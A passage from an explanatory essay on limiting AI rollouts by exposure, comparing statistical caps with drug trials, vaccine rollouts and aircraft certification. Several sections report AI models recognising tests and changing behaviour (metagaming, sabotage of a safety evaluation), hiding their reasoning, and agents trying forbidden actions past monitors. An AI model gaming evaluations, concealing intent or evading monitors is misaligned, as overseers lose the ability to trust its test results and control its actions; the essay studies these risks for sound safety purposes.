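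The number of attempts per person can therefore matter more than the number of people. Suppose a service has 100,000 users. Ten of them are attackers who each make 5,000 attempts, and every attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Each attacker then has a 39% chance of succeeding at least once:

| Cap | Attackers expected to succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 3.9 |
| 50,000 users | 2.0 |
| 50 attempts per user | 0.05 |

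A cap on users alone would have to be about 1,300 to have the same effect as the quota. Even that figure assumes attackers are as likely to be excluded as anyone else, but people with a strong reason to want access may well sign up first. The quota also gives attackers fewer chances to learn from the model's refusals. Attackers can open extra accounts or wait for the quota to renew, so the quota works best with identity checks and a limit on total attempts over a long period.

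For failures caused by deliberate attacks, a better unit of exposure is one determined attacker with a given amount of time. A developer can hire people to attack the model and count how many succeed. If 30 skilled testers each spend a week on it and all fail, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10% on the chance that a similar attacker would succeed in a week. This bound is weak, but it applies to the people most likely to cause the failure, unlike a bound estimated from a million ordinary conversations.

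### Failures that nobody notices

A clean record contains no failures that anyone noticed. If people or software detect only a fraction d of failures, and detection doesn't depend on the circumstances, the chance of recording a failure on one query is dp. Seeing none in n queries therefore gives

dp ≤ 3/n, so p ≤ 3/(dn).

The cap shrinks in proportion to d. To keep the chance of any failure below ε, a developer can allow

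N ≤ εdn/3.

With 100,000 clean queries and d = 10%, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in 33,000 to one in 3,300. For ε = 1%, the cap falls from 333 queries to 33. The Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior also cuts the cap about tenfold, from 1,010 queries to 101.

Missed failures also delay the decision to stop. If a developer learns of only one failure in ten, an average of ten will have happened by the time it learns of the first, even if that one is reported immediately. If the developer stops the rollout after ten recorded failures, it should expect that about 100 have happened.

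Developers can estimate d by mixing known failures into the material that graders check. If the graders find 10 out of 100, the best estimate is 10%, but the true value could plausibly be as low as 5.5%. Using the lower figure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 30/n to 55/n. The planted failures also have to resemble real ones, because a grader that catches every crude insult may still miss a subtly wrong medical dose.

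OpenAI's replay study shows how much can depend on d. Williams and colleagues' detection threshold of one in 35,000 conversations is based on the assumption that their search catches every new kind of misbehaviour with at least ten examples. If the search could recognise only a tenth of the examples, the threshold would be one in 3,500. The direct evidence that the search works is its ability to have found calculator hacking before release, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is a single, fairly common behaviour.

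Deception may be especially hard to detect, because graders often have to read the model's written reasoning to see what it intended. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. In their tests on public conversations, the average forecast error for deception rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 when the grader couldn't see the reasoning, though this difference could be due to chance. Outside auditors usually can't see the reasoning.

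### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently from how it behaves with real users. Williams and colleagues measured how often this might happen with GPT-5.2 in real ChatGPT conversations, replayed conversations and conventional tests. They used three measures:

- **Recognition.** A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each conversation and judged whether it was a test.
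- **Stated awareness.** A monitor looked for places where the model's reasoning explicitly mentioned being evaluated for its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.
- **Metagaming.** Another monitor looked for reasoning about how graders or overseers would judge the model.

| | Recognition | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
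| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The recognition figures show that a detector can distinguish test conversations from real ones when asked directly. They don't show that GPT-5.2 was considering whether it was being tested while it worked. The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Some of the 5.4% of real conversations that it misclassified as tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

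The rates also varied widely between tests. In a test of whether the model would sabotage a safety evaluation, 44% of the samples showed stated awareness and 96% showed metagaming. In several other tests, both rates were close to zero. A developer could use these rates to decide which tests to trust most.

If a model recognises a fraction a of the n tests and always behaves well on those, only the remaining (1 − a)n tests are informative, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/((1 − a)n). If a is 76%, the metagaming rate in the cheating tests, the bound is about four times as high, so the cap should be about a quarter as large. If a is 99%, the bound is a hundred times as high.

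These corrections are pessimistic because a model may detect a test without changing its behaviour. However, a monitor judged that metagaming often affected the model's decisions, with an average influence score of 73 out of 100 in the cheating tests, compared with 0.08 in real conversations. The scores don't show whether this influence made the behaviour better or worse, and the monitors can't detect awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

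Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem, as all three of their rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The rates were similar partly because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started itself. A replay with a new model or simulated tools might be easier to recognise.

For common failures, a developer can therefore base the cap on replayed conversations and avoid most of the correction. But these conversations rarely include the situations that could lead to the most severe failures, such as a chance to disable monitoring software. Estimates for those failures still depend on artificial tests, which models recognise most easily.

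## Drug trials and vaccine rollouts

New drugs are tested on increasing numbers of people before they reach the public, with exposure measured by how many people take the drug. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Phases of an investigation* gives the usual sizes. Phase 1, when people first take the drug, generally involves 20 to 80 people. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in patients, usually no more than several hundred. Phase 3 usually includes several hundred to several thousand people.

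Each move to a larger trial requires a decision. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 30 days to review a company's plans before the first trial, and it can put a trial on hold if participants would face unreasonable risk. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, estimates that about 70% of drugs continue after phase 1, 33% after phase 2 and 25–30% after phase 3. Together, these rates imply that about six or seven in every 100 drugs get through all three phases. Many of the others fail because they don't work, so the trials filter out ineffective drugs as well as dangerous ones.

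### The rarest harm each phase can reveal

In the 1990s, regulators from the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on how many people should take a drug before it is approved for long-term use against a condition that isn't life-threatening. The International Conference on Harmonisation prepared their guideline, which is usually called ICH E1. FDA's version, *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety for Drugs* (1995), puts the expected total at about 1,500 people. Of these, 300 to 600 should take the drug for six months and 100 for at least a year.

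The rule of three gives the rarest harm that has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among a given number of people:

| Stage | People taking the drug | Rarest harm likely to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 80 | 1 in 27 |
| Phase 2 | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Phase 3 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| ICH E1, any duration | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| ICH E1, six months | 600 | 1 in 200 |
| ICH E1, one year | 100 | 1 in 33 |

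These figures are optimistic, because in most trials some participants take a placebo or another drug. A harm that appears once may also look like an ordinary illness. Under the guideline, trials aren't expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000.

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000. A trial of 1,500 people has only a 14% chance of including at least one case, but if a million people take the drug after approval, about 100 will have liver failure. By the standards of the confidence horizon, going from 1,500 people to a million is reckless. Regulators allow it because they weigh the harm they can see, and the harm they may have missed, against the benefit to patients, rather than trying to avoid every failure.

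The guideline therefore makes exceptions to its numbers. It recommends testing more people if a similar drug has caused a specific serious harm, if animal studies suggest that harm may appear late, or if the benefit is small or will reach only a fraction of those treated, as with some preventive drugs for healthy people. Fewer may be enough if the disease is rare. Japan accepted as few as 500 patients because it also required monitoring after launch. An AI regulator could similarly allow a shorter test for a developer that monitors its deployment closely, provided the failures are recoverable.

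### Dosing one person first

The size of a trial phase limits how many people take a drug, but it doesn't determine how many take it before anyone knows how the first person reacted. On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London joined the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells. Six received the drug and two salt water. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006) reports that staff started the infusions at 8 a.m. and gave them ten minutes apart.

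Five of the six men developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions. The last of the six received the drug at 9 a.m., so staff had almost no time to see a reaction in the first man before dosing the others. Within 16 hours all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They all survived, but two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

According to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007), the plan for the trial was to ramp up the dose from 0.1 to 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight across four groups of eight. Staff would observe each group for at least 14 days before the next one started. These precautions protected the later groups but not the six men in the first.

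The society recommended a "proper interval" between individuals, long enough for problems to emerge before the next person's dose. In one of its designs, staff treat people in pairs, one with the drug and one with a placebo. With six pairs treated a day apart, the first dose level would have taken six days instead of a morning, and probably one man would have become ill instead of six.

The interval must also be long enough for test results to come back. In the TGN1412 trial, an outside laboratory analysed the blood samples, and the results weren't available as the men got worse. An AI developer that tries a new agent on one customer for a day, but takes a week to read the logs, needs an interval of at least eight days.

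Dosing people one at a time helps more when the harm is common. If each person has a chance q of a severe reaction, treating six people at once harms 6q people on average. Treating them one at a time and stopping at the first reaction harms at most one person, with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁶. The expected number harmed falls from six to one if everyone reacts, and from 0.6 to 0.47 if one person in ten does. At one in 10,000, there is practically no difference. Dosing one person first therefore protects against reactions that are common and fast. The same approach is an easy precaution against a new AI model that fails for nearly everyone, but it can't replace a large trial.

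Later in 2006, a British government expert group recommended giving the first dose to only one person in trials like this one, as Pharmafile reported in *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) now generally expects it for every group in an early trial. The EMA's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* also sets conditions for continuing:

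- Staff review all the data on the first person before treating the rest of the group, and all the data on the group before starting the next.
- One serious reaction to the drug in a healthy volunteer stops the dosing. So do two severe reactions in the same group, even if neither meets the definition of "serious".
- If a reaction appears after the decision to raise the dose, for example on day seven when the review took place after 48 hours, it counts in the next review.

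Investigators may write the protocol so that they can extend a review if new data are worrying, but they have to amend the protocol formally to shorten a review before a dose increase. AI developers could easily adopt a similar rule, under which any safety team could delay an expansion on its own authority but bringing one forward would need outside approval.

### How RotaShield's failure set the size of later trials

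Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children. In 1999 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that it killed 600,000 children under five a year worldwide, but only about 20 in the United States. RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine to reach the market, received its US licence in August 1998.

In the trials before licensing, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 infants in the comparison groups developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another. If the vaccine did not affect the risk, a split at least this lopsided would occur 39% of the time. The package insert listed the obstruction as a possible side effect, and the CDC's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring after the launch.

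By June 1999, doctors had given about 1.5 million doses of rotavirus vaccine. The CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* describes 15 cases that had reached the government's reporting system by early July. About 51 infants in 100,000 have an intussusception in their first year, so roughly the same number of cases would have occurred within a week of a dose by chance.

The CDC was still worried, because doctors report only some of the cases they see and 12 of the 15 infants had developed symptoms within a week of a dose. Early data from a California health organisation and from Minnesota both showed rates about six times normal during that week, though these were based on only one infant in California and three in Minnesota. The CDC recommended postponing vaccination until November, when it expected to have more data. Rotavirus season was still four to six months away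 in most of the country, so waiting would do American children little harm.

The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. Later studies estimated the extra risk at about one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants. At that rate, the trials before licensing would have produced one extra case on average, with a 37% chance of none. Infants were supposed to get three doses each, so the 1.5 million doses went to between 500,000 and 1.5 million infants, which implies roughly 50 to 150 extra cases.

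Merck was developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and now knew which failure to look for. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, most of them Merck employees, explain how this determined the size of the trial. The company expected about 50 intussusceptions per 100,000 infants per year without the vaccine. It would count cases in a window of 102 days, made up of 30 days after each of the first two doses and 42 days after the third. With 60,000 infants, half of them on placebo, a harmless vaccine would give

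60,000 × (102/365) × (50/100,000) ≈ 8 cases.

Eight cases are enough to rule out a large increase in risk. If the vaccine multiplied the risk by ten, 10 of every 11 cases would be in the vaccinated group. The chance that four or fewer of eight cases would be in that group is then about 0.4%, so an even split would be strong evidence against a tenfold risk. The chance of five or fewer is 3%, just above the 2.5% that the trial's standard allowed, so the vaccine could pass only if no more than four of the eight cases were in the vaccinated group.

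If 60,000 infants weren't enough, Merck would add 10,000 at a time, up to 100,000. An independent board reviewed each confirmed case as it came in and could recommend stopping the trial. Its guideline was to consider stopping once the excess of cases among vaccinated infants became statistically significant. Six cases in the vaccine group and none on placebo would meet that standard, because if the vaccine were harmless, six cases would all fall in the vaccine group only once in 64 times.

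A separate limit compared cases in the week after each dose with placebo cases over the whole window. Three vaccine cases and no placebo cases would have reached this limit. It was included because most of RotaShield's extra cases had occurred within a week of a dose, and knowing when a failure is likely to happen can make it much easier to detect. One extra case per 10,000 infants less than doubles the risk over 102 days. But only about one infant in 100,000 has an intussusception in any given week, so if all the extra cases fall in the week after one dose, the risk in that week is about 11 times the normal risk.

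The board checked the results repeatedly without the usual statistical correction. Because its checks could only stop the trial, this made a false alarm more likely. In Merck's simulations, a harmless vaccine had a 6% chance of crossing a stopping limit, and a vaccine as dangerous as RotaShield had an 85–91% chance. In an AI ramp, by contrast, repeated checks can let a dangerous system pass.

The results from the first 60,000 infants didn't meet the standard, so Merck enrolled about 10,000 more, and the vaccine passed. A trial of fixed size would have needed about 85,000, but Merck couldn't know in advance how long its trial would take or what it would cost. The trial for the other successor, Rotarix, enrolled 63,225 infants.

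Staff also tried to find every case. They contacted families 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. This put d, from the previous section, close to 1. Very few AI developers could claim the same for harm that happens outside the chat window.

Even so, both successors turned out to carry some risk. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* puts the risk at about one to six extra cases per 100,000 infants in several high- and middle-income countries, while studies in Africa found no significant increase. At three extra cases per 100,000, Merck's 35,000 vaccinated infants would have had about one extra case, in addition to five that would have happened anyway. *Removing the Age Restrictions for Rotavirus Vaccination* describes studies that found four to six times the normal risk in the week after the first dose, an increase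 too small for the trials to detect. Health authorities kept recommending the vaccines because the benefits were far larger than the risk.

### What withdrawing RotaShield cost

By the same reasoning, RotaShield might have been worth using in poorer countries. Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, note that rotavirus was killing about 500,000 young children a year in Africa and Asia, and that a decision to avoid rare harm in the United States had hindered efforts to prevent those deaths.

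If RotaShield had gone to 100 million infants a year, roughly the number born on the two continents, it would have caused about 10,000 obstructions at a rate of one in 10,000. All of them could conceivably have been fatal only where infants can't reach a surgeon. Even then, the vaccine would have saved lives on balance if it had prevented more than 2% of the rotavirus deaths.

This calculation is hypothetical. Poor countries would still have had to buy and deliver the vaccine, and parents might have refused one that American doctors had stopped using. But it shows that the right cap depends on what people lose by going without. A limit that makes sense for a country with 20 deaths a year can be far too strict for a region with half a million. The same could be true of an AI system that gives medical advice, if some of its users have a doctor nearby and others have none.

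### Monitoring after licensing

Reports to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System revealed RotaShield's problem. The system accepts reports from anyone, including doctors, manufacturers and patients, but nobody has to look for cases, and it doesn't count vaccinated people who stayed well.

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the CDC and health organisations across the country, uses patients' electronic records, so it includes people who had no problems after vaccination. In 2003 researchers replayed its old data as though they had arrived week by week, to see what regular checks would have found. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, the checks identified RotaShield's link to intussusception relatively easily. Since 2005 the Datalink has used this method, called rapid cycle analysis, on newly licensed vaccines.

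At each check, researchers compare the number of cases so far with the number they would expect without the vaccine. For example, about one infant in 100,000 will have an intussusception by chance in the week after a dose. If 100,000 doses are followed by six cases, that count is about 300 times as likely under a sixfold risk as under the normal risk. Researchers raise an alarm when this ratio passes a threshold, which they set high enough to allow for the repeated checks.

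In principle, a monitoring system could have detected a risk like RotaShield's after 100,000 doses instead of 1.5 million, but only if it recorded all of those doses. The California organisation had given only 16,627 in six months. If a system covers 5% of a country's patients, the country will have given two million doses by the time the system has recorded 100,000. A company that runs its own AI model can see most of the model's traffic, which should be a large advantage. The advantage is smaller for models that customers download and run themselves.

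*Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* notes that early on there is too little data to correct for differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, so a larger study should follow up any alarm. Researchers also usually decide in advance which outcomes to monitor. For example, *Near real-time surveillance and tree-based data mining* (2025) monitored two new vaccines against respiratory syncytial virus in older adults by checking 12 outcomes every two weeks. Detecting a harm that isn't on the list requires another method, such as the data mining the study also used.

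The Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine shows that such monitoring can detect very rare harms. On 13 April 2021, the CDC and FDA recommended a pause after six women had developed blood clots in the brain along with low platelet counts. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses by then, so the known rate was less than one in a million. The main trial had vaccinated about 22,000 people, so at that rate it had only a 2% chance of including a case.

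Six cases of clots with low platelet counts were enough because clots usually occur with normal or high counts, and doctors in Europe had recently seen the same pattern after AstraZeneca's vaccine. The 15 cases of intussusception after RotaShield had been ambiguous because infants also get the condition without the vaccine. Similarly, it should take far fewer cases to recognise a strange AI failure that people hardly ever cause themselves than a slight increase in ordinary bad advice.

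During the ten-day pause, the agencies warned doctors that a standard treatment for clots could be dangerous for these patients, and the number of confirmed cases rose from six to 15. Part of the increase probably came from doctors knowing what to look for, which suggests that the first count had missed many cases. The agencies then let vaccination resume with a warning, and the FDA restricted the vaccine a year later. The pause did relatively little harm because most Americans could get another vaccine. In a country with no alternative, the same pause during a wave of infections might have caused more deaths than the clots.

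### Two vaccines, each given to 800,000 children

Two other vaccines went to about the same number of children, but health authorities learned very different amounts from the two rollouts.

In its main trial, the malaria vaccine RTS,S prevented many cases of malaria. But vaccinated children had more meningitis and more cerebral malaria than those in the control group, and more of the vaccinated girls died. Any of these three differences could have been due to chance, so the World Health Organization (WHO) asked for pilots before it would recommend the vaccine widely. Starting in 2019, Ghana, Kenya and Malawi introduced it in some areas, chosen at random, while similar areas waited. Researchers tracked illness and deaths in both.

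By October 2021 more than 800,000 children had received the vaccine. None of the three problems had appeared in the comparison, and the WHO recommended wider use.

The Philippines began giving Dengvaxia, a vaccine against dengue, to schoolchildren in April 2016, within months of approving it. More than 800,000 children had received it when the manufacturer, Sanofi, announced in November 2017 that the vaccine could make dengue more severe in people who had not had the disease before vaccination. A second dengue infection is often worse than the first, and in these children the vaccine seems to act like a first infection. The government suspended the programme.

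There had been a warning in this case too. In the third year of one trial, vaccinated children aged two to five were more likely than unvaccinated ones to need hospital treatment for dengue. Regulators responded by setting a minimum age of nine. But age was partly a stand-in for past infection, since older children are more likely to have had dengue. The researchers couldn't separate the effects of the two at first, because they had taken blood before vaccination from only a small share of the participants. If one in ten of the Filipino children had never been infected, the programme put more than 80,000 children at risk.

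A slower rollout alone might not have prevented this. The harm took years to develop and affected a minority, while the average child benefited. If the government had started with 8,000 children and watched them for six months before expanding, it would probably have seen nothing wrong. It needed a blood test for past infection, which the WHO later recommended before vaccination. Without one, it needed a comparison group and several years of follow-up. The three African countries had comparison areas and had specified beforehand which problems to look for. These precautions mattered more than the number of children, which was nearly the same.

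Both decisions had drawbacks. In the Philippines, many parents lost confidence in other vaccines too. In Africa, more than six years passed between European regulators' favourable opinion on RTS,S in 2015 and the WHO's recommendation. Malaria was killing over 260,000 African children under five a year. If faster expansion could have prevented even 5% of those deaths, it would have saved about 13,000 children a year. The pilots may not have caused the whole delay, since limited supplies and money might have slowed the vaccine anyway. But anyone who caps a useful product should estimate the harm from delaying it as well as the harm it might do.

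### What carries over to AI

AI developers would gain most from copying the way Merck designed its trial around a known failure. Suppose an existing model gives a certain dangerous reply once in 100,000 answers, and the developer wants to rule out that a new model does so ten times as often. By Merck's standard, the developer could send half of the traffic to each model and wait for about eight cases. If the new model is no worse, this takes around 800,000 answers, or less than half a minute of ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic. The developer would still have to recognise every case, and a tenfold increase is a high limit for a service as large as ChatGPT.

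Harm that develops slowly outside the conversation is harder to detect. A developer would need something like the calls to parents, perhaps a group of volunteers who agree to be contacted weeks later. This follow-up would take about as long as it does in medicine.

Medicine's numbers are more reliable than an AI developer's for three reasons. One is that people's reactions are largely independent, while copies of an AI model can all fail together. A bad batch of vaccine can harm many people at once, but intussusception in one infant doesn't cause it in another, so Merck could treat 35,000 vaccinated infants as nearly 35,000 separate trials.

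Drugs and vaccines also stay the same after testing. Merck tested the final formulation of RotaTeq for four years, and infants later received that formulation. OpenAI, by contrast, released several successors to GPT-5 in the seven months that Williams and colleagues studied. If an AI developer ran a four-year trial, the model would be obsolete long before the trial ended. AI developers also have to deal with users who try to make the model fail, a problem drug companies don't have with patients.

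The third is that harm in medicine builds up one patient at a time, which lets regulators drop the numeric cap when they license a product. RotaShield went from about 10,000 infants in trials to 1.5 million doses in nine months, and no rule required a stage in between. Prescriptions, approved uses and supply still limit how many people take a drug, but regulators mostly rely on monitoring and their power to stop a drug's use.

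The same approach could work for a chatbot's recoverable failures, as long as someone is monitoring the model and can withdraw it. But the gradual expansion of drug testing doesn't justify removing the cap after a few thousand successful trials if failures would be unrecoverable.

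## Aircraft certification and fleet growth

Aviation regulators don't cap the number of new aircraft. Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type, the manufacturer has to show that the worst failures are "extremely improbable", so unlikely that nobody expects one during the combined service lives of all aircraft of that type. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, gives the probability as about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour. This limit applies separately to each "catastrophic failure condition", meaning a failure or combination of failures that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

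### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that faults in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted Concorde to have less than one severe accident from system faults per ten million hours. Adding up the probabilities of every hazard was impractical, so they assumed at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the total, or one per billion hours.

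Whether this rate is low enough depends on how much the aircraft fly. If 4,800 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they accumulate 432 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have a 35% chance of occurring at least once in that time. A hundred such conditions would cause about 43 accidents, so most must be far below the limit for the type to be safe. The FAA says its figures are not targets for the accident rate.

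By the rule of three, demonstrating a failure rate of at most one in a billion per flight hour would take three billion flight hours without a failure. That is about seven times as many hours as all 4,800 aircraft would fly before retiring.

### Redundancy, analysis and controlled development

Certification starts from a rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely. Manufacturers therefore fit backups and calculate the chance that everything fails together. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault disables the backup at most a thousandth of the time, and the remaining component fails at most once in a million hours. Multiplying the two gives a combined failure rate of at most one in a billion hours. Engineers can check both figures from operating records, but they could never check the combined rate that way.

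Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, an assumption that Butler and Finelli criticised when it was applied to software. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for anything that could disable the main system and its backup together, such as a leak onto neighbouring equipment, a bird strike or a shared maintenance error. A calculated probability of one in a billion isn't accepted if experience shows that the failure can happen.

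Mistakes in software need a different approach, because every copy has them from the start. The FAA accepts that testing every state of a complex system may be impossible, so it lets manufacturers rely on a controlled development process. Manufacturers write down what the software must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, has 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the lowest of the four levels that have any objectives.

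Bishop and colleagues note that Western aviation regulators ask only for evidence of good development practice, not for any probability of design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator also wants independent checks that include statistical testing, though usually for systems with less extreme requirements.

### How 1,000 test flights could be enough

Meeting 71 objectives doesn't give anyone a failure rate. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest what it does give, which is confidence that the software has no fault that could cause a catastrophe. They write this probability as p_nf, for "non-faulty". If the software does have such a fault, it fails on any one flight with probability p_F. The chance of surviving n independent flights is then

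p_nf + (1 − p_nf)(1 − p_F)ⁿ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as the number of flights grows, but the first stays the same. An assessor who is 99% confident that the software is fault-free can therefore expect at least a 99% chance of no failure, whether aircraft of that type make a million flights or a billion.

The remaining 1% still matters, because faulty software might fail almost immediately. Test flights make that less likely. Rushby and colleagues assume about 1,000 test flights before certification, while a successful aircraft type may make between 100 million and a billion flights in its lifetime. They argue that certifiers need only enough confidence for perhaps the first six months of a small fleet, rather than for the type's whole lifetime. The record from those months then supports a larger fleet for the next six.

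This is the confidence bootstrapping described earlier, so the same worst-case formula shows how the numbers could work. Suppose p_nf is 99% and each aircraft makes four flights a day:

| Period | Aircraft | Earlier flights without a failure | Flights in the period | Highest chance of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six months | 10 | 1,000 | 7,200 | 0.66% |
| Second six months | 30 | 8,200 | 21,600 | 0.45% |
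| Third six months | 60 | 29,800 | 43,200 | 0.32% |
| Whole life, judged at the start | – | 1,000 | 100 million | just under 1% |

The test flights reduce the highest possible risk in the first six months from 1% to 0.66%. They barely change the lifetime risk, which depends on the 99%.

It is hard to know whether a critical program has a 99% chance of being fault-free. Rushby and colleagues suggest asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail in service, or counting the systems that have never failed. They say both approaches have weaknesses. An aircraft also contains more than one critical program. If it had 20, each with an independent 99% chance of being fault-free, the chance that all 20 were fault-free would be only 82%.

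Rushby and colleagues were explaining how certification may already work, and they proposed asking certifiers whether the explanation is plausible. No regulator uses the formula to set the size of a fleet. New fleets are small at first because factories take time to build aircraft, and they grow with production whether or not their safety record supports it. An AI developer can't count on a similar delay, because it can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day of release.

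### Twin-engine flights far from an airport

Regulators set a numeric limit on how far a twin-engine aircraft may fly from an airport, because if one engine stops, the crew has to reach a runway on the other. They raise the limit based on operating records. Twin-engine aircraft once had to stay within 60 minutes of a suitable airport. The FAA raised the limit for approved aircraft to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. The rules for flights beyond 60 minutes are called ETOPS, now short for "extended operations".

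The old limit was expensive. According to EncycloReader's copy of Wikipedia's article on ETOPS, TWA flew the first 120-minute service on 1 February 1985, from Boston to Paris. Its twin-engine Boeing 767 burned 3.2 tonnes less fuel per hour than the three-engine aircraft it could replace, so TWA was willing to spend $2.6 million adapting each 767.

The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)* describes the standard route to approval, which normally requires the world fleet of a given aircraft-engine combination to have 250,000 engine-hours of service. The fleet's rate of in-flight engine shutdowns, averaged over 12 months, must also be low enough for the diversion time the manufacturer wants.

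A simple calculation shows why longer diversions need more reliable engines. If each engine shuts down at a rate of λ per hour, the chance that one of the two does so in a given hour is 2λ. The chance that the other one also stops during a diversion of T hours is λT. If the shutdowns are independent, the rate of losing both engines is 2λ²T per flight hour:

| Diversion time | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours at that rate | Loss of both engines per billion flight hours |
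|---|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

The last column is too high in one respect, because aircraft spend only part of a flight at the maximum distance from an airport, but it leaves out shared causes such as contaminated fuel. For 120-minute approval, a manufacturer whose engines meet only the 0.05 limit must list repairs that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

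Regulators decide when to raise the limit by counting single-engine shutdowns. These are a precursor, meaning an event that can lead to a catastrophe but usually doesn't. Showing directly that aircraft lose both engines no more than 2.4 times per billion flight hours would take about 1.25 billion flight hours without such a loss. Regulators can instead estimate that rate from single-engine shutdowns over 125,000 flight hours, a ten-thousandth as many, without waiting for fatal accidents.

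Five shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours meet the limit for 180 minutes, but the true shutdown rate could plausibly be twice the observed rate. The rate of losing both engines would then be four times as high, because it is proportional to the square of the shutdown rate.

Besides the count, the FAA requires the manufacturer to list every shutdown with its circumstances and, unless the fleet's rate is already low enough, to show that it has fixed the causes it could find. After approval, the manufacturer has to keep the rate below the threshold. The approval thresholds were still in force in September 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the rules.

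An AI developer could use a similar rule for agents. Suppose an agent does serious damage only if it attempts a forbidden action and a separate monitor fails to block it. Blocked attempts would correspond to engine shutdowns, and the time the agent may run without human review to the diversion time. If the agent makes one attempt in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one attempt in 1,000, the damage occurs once in ten million hours. The developer could extend unreviewed runs from an hour to a day once the rate of blocked attempts fell below a threshold.

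Pilots can hardly overlook a stopped engine, but a fall in blocked attempts could mean either that the agent is behaving better or that the monitor is missing more, so the developer would have to keep testing the monitor with planted attempts. The assumption that attempts and monitor failures are independent is also harder to defend, because an agent that tries to hide a forbidden action makes the two more likely to happen together.

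### Approval without a service record

Boeing's 777 had approval for 180-minute diversions when it entered service in 1995, before it had carried any paying passengers. Extra testing took the place of the usual record. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) later wrote ETOPS into its general regulations, which include a similar route called Early ETOPS. To use it, a manufacturer has to:

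- identify relevant problems on its earlier aircraft and show how the new design prevents them;
- run the engine in a test with its surrounding equipment, then take it completely apart and inspect it;
- put any auxiliary power unit that the approval depends on through the equivalent of 3,000 flights;
- fly at least one aircraft on diversions of the maximum length, including some on one engine;
- report problems to the FAA as they occur and track them until they are solved.

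The United Arab Emirates' aviation regulator, the GCAA, similarly considers 180 minutes feasible from the first day of service if the manufacturer has completed every part of an agreed plan (*CAAP 21*).

These tests can't show that the shutdown rate is below 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours. Another FAA route replaces some of the test flying with 15,000 engine-hours of service. Even if no engine shut down in that time, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.2 per 1,000, ten times the threshold. Most of the confidence has to come from knowing why earlier engines failed and removing those causes.

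The 777 justified that confidence well enough that the FAA later gave it selective approval for 207-minute diversions, according to Defense Daily. An AI developer could make the same kind of argument for a failure whose causes it understood from earlier models. The argument would be weaker for a new ability, because there are no earlier failures to study.

### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX fleet grew while its regulator, the FAA, was wrong about the risk. Boeing had added flight-control software called MCAS, which pushes the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicates that the nose is too high. Late in certification, the FAA delegated final approval of MCAS to Boeing, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

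On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. The agency's certification engineers reviewed MCAS in detail only after the crash, and some first learned then how the whole system worked.

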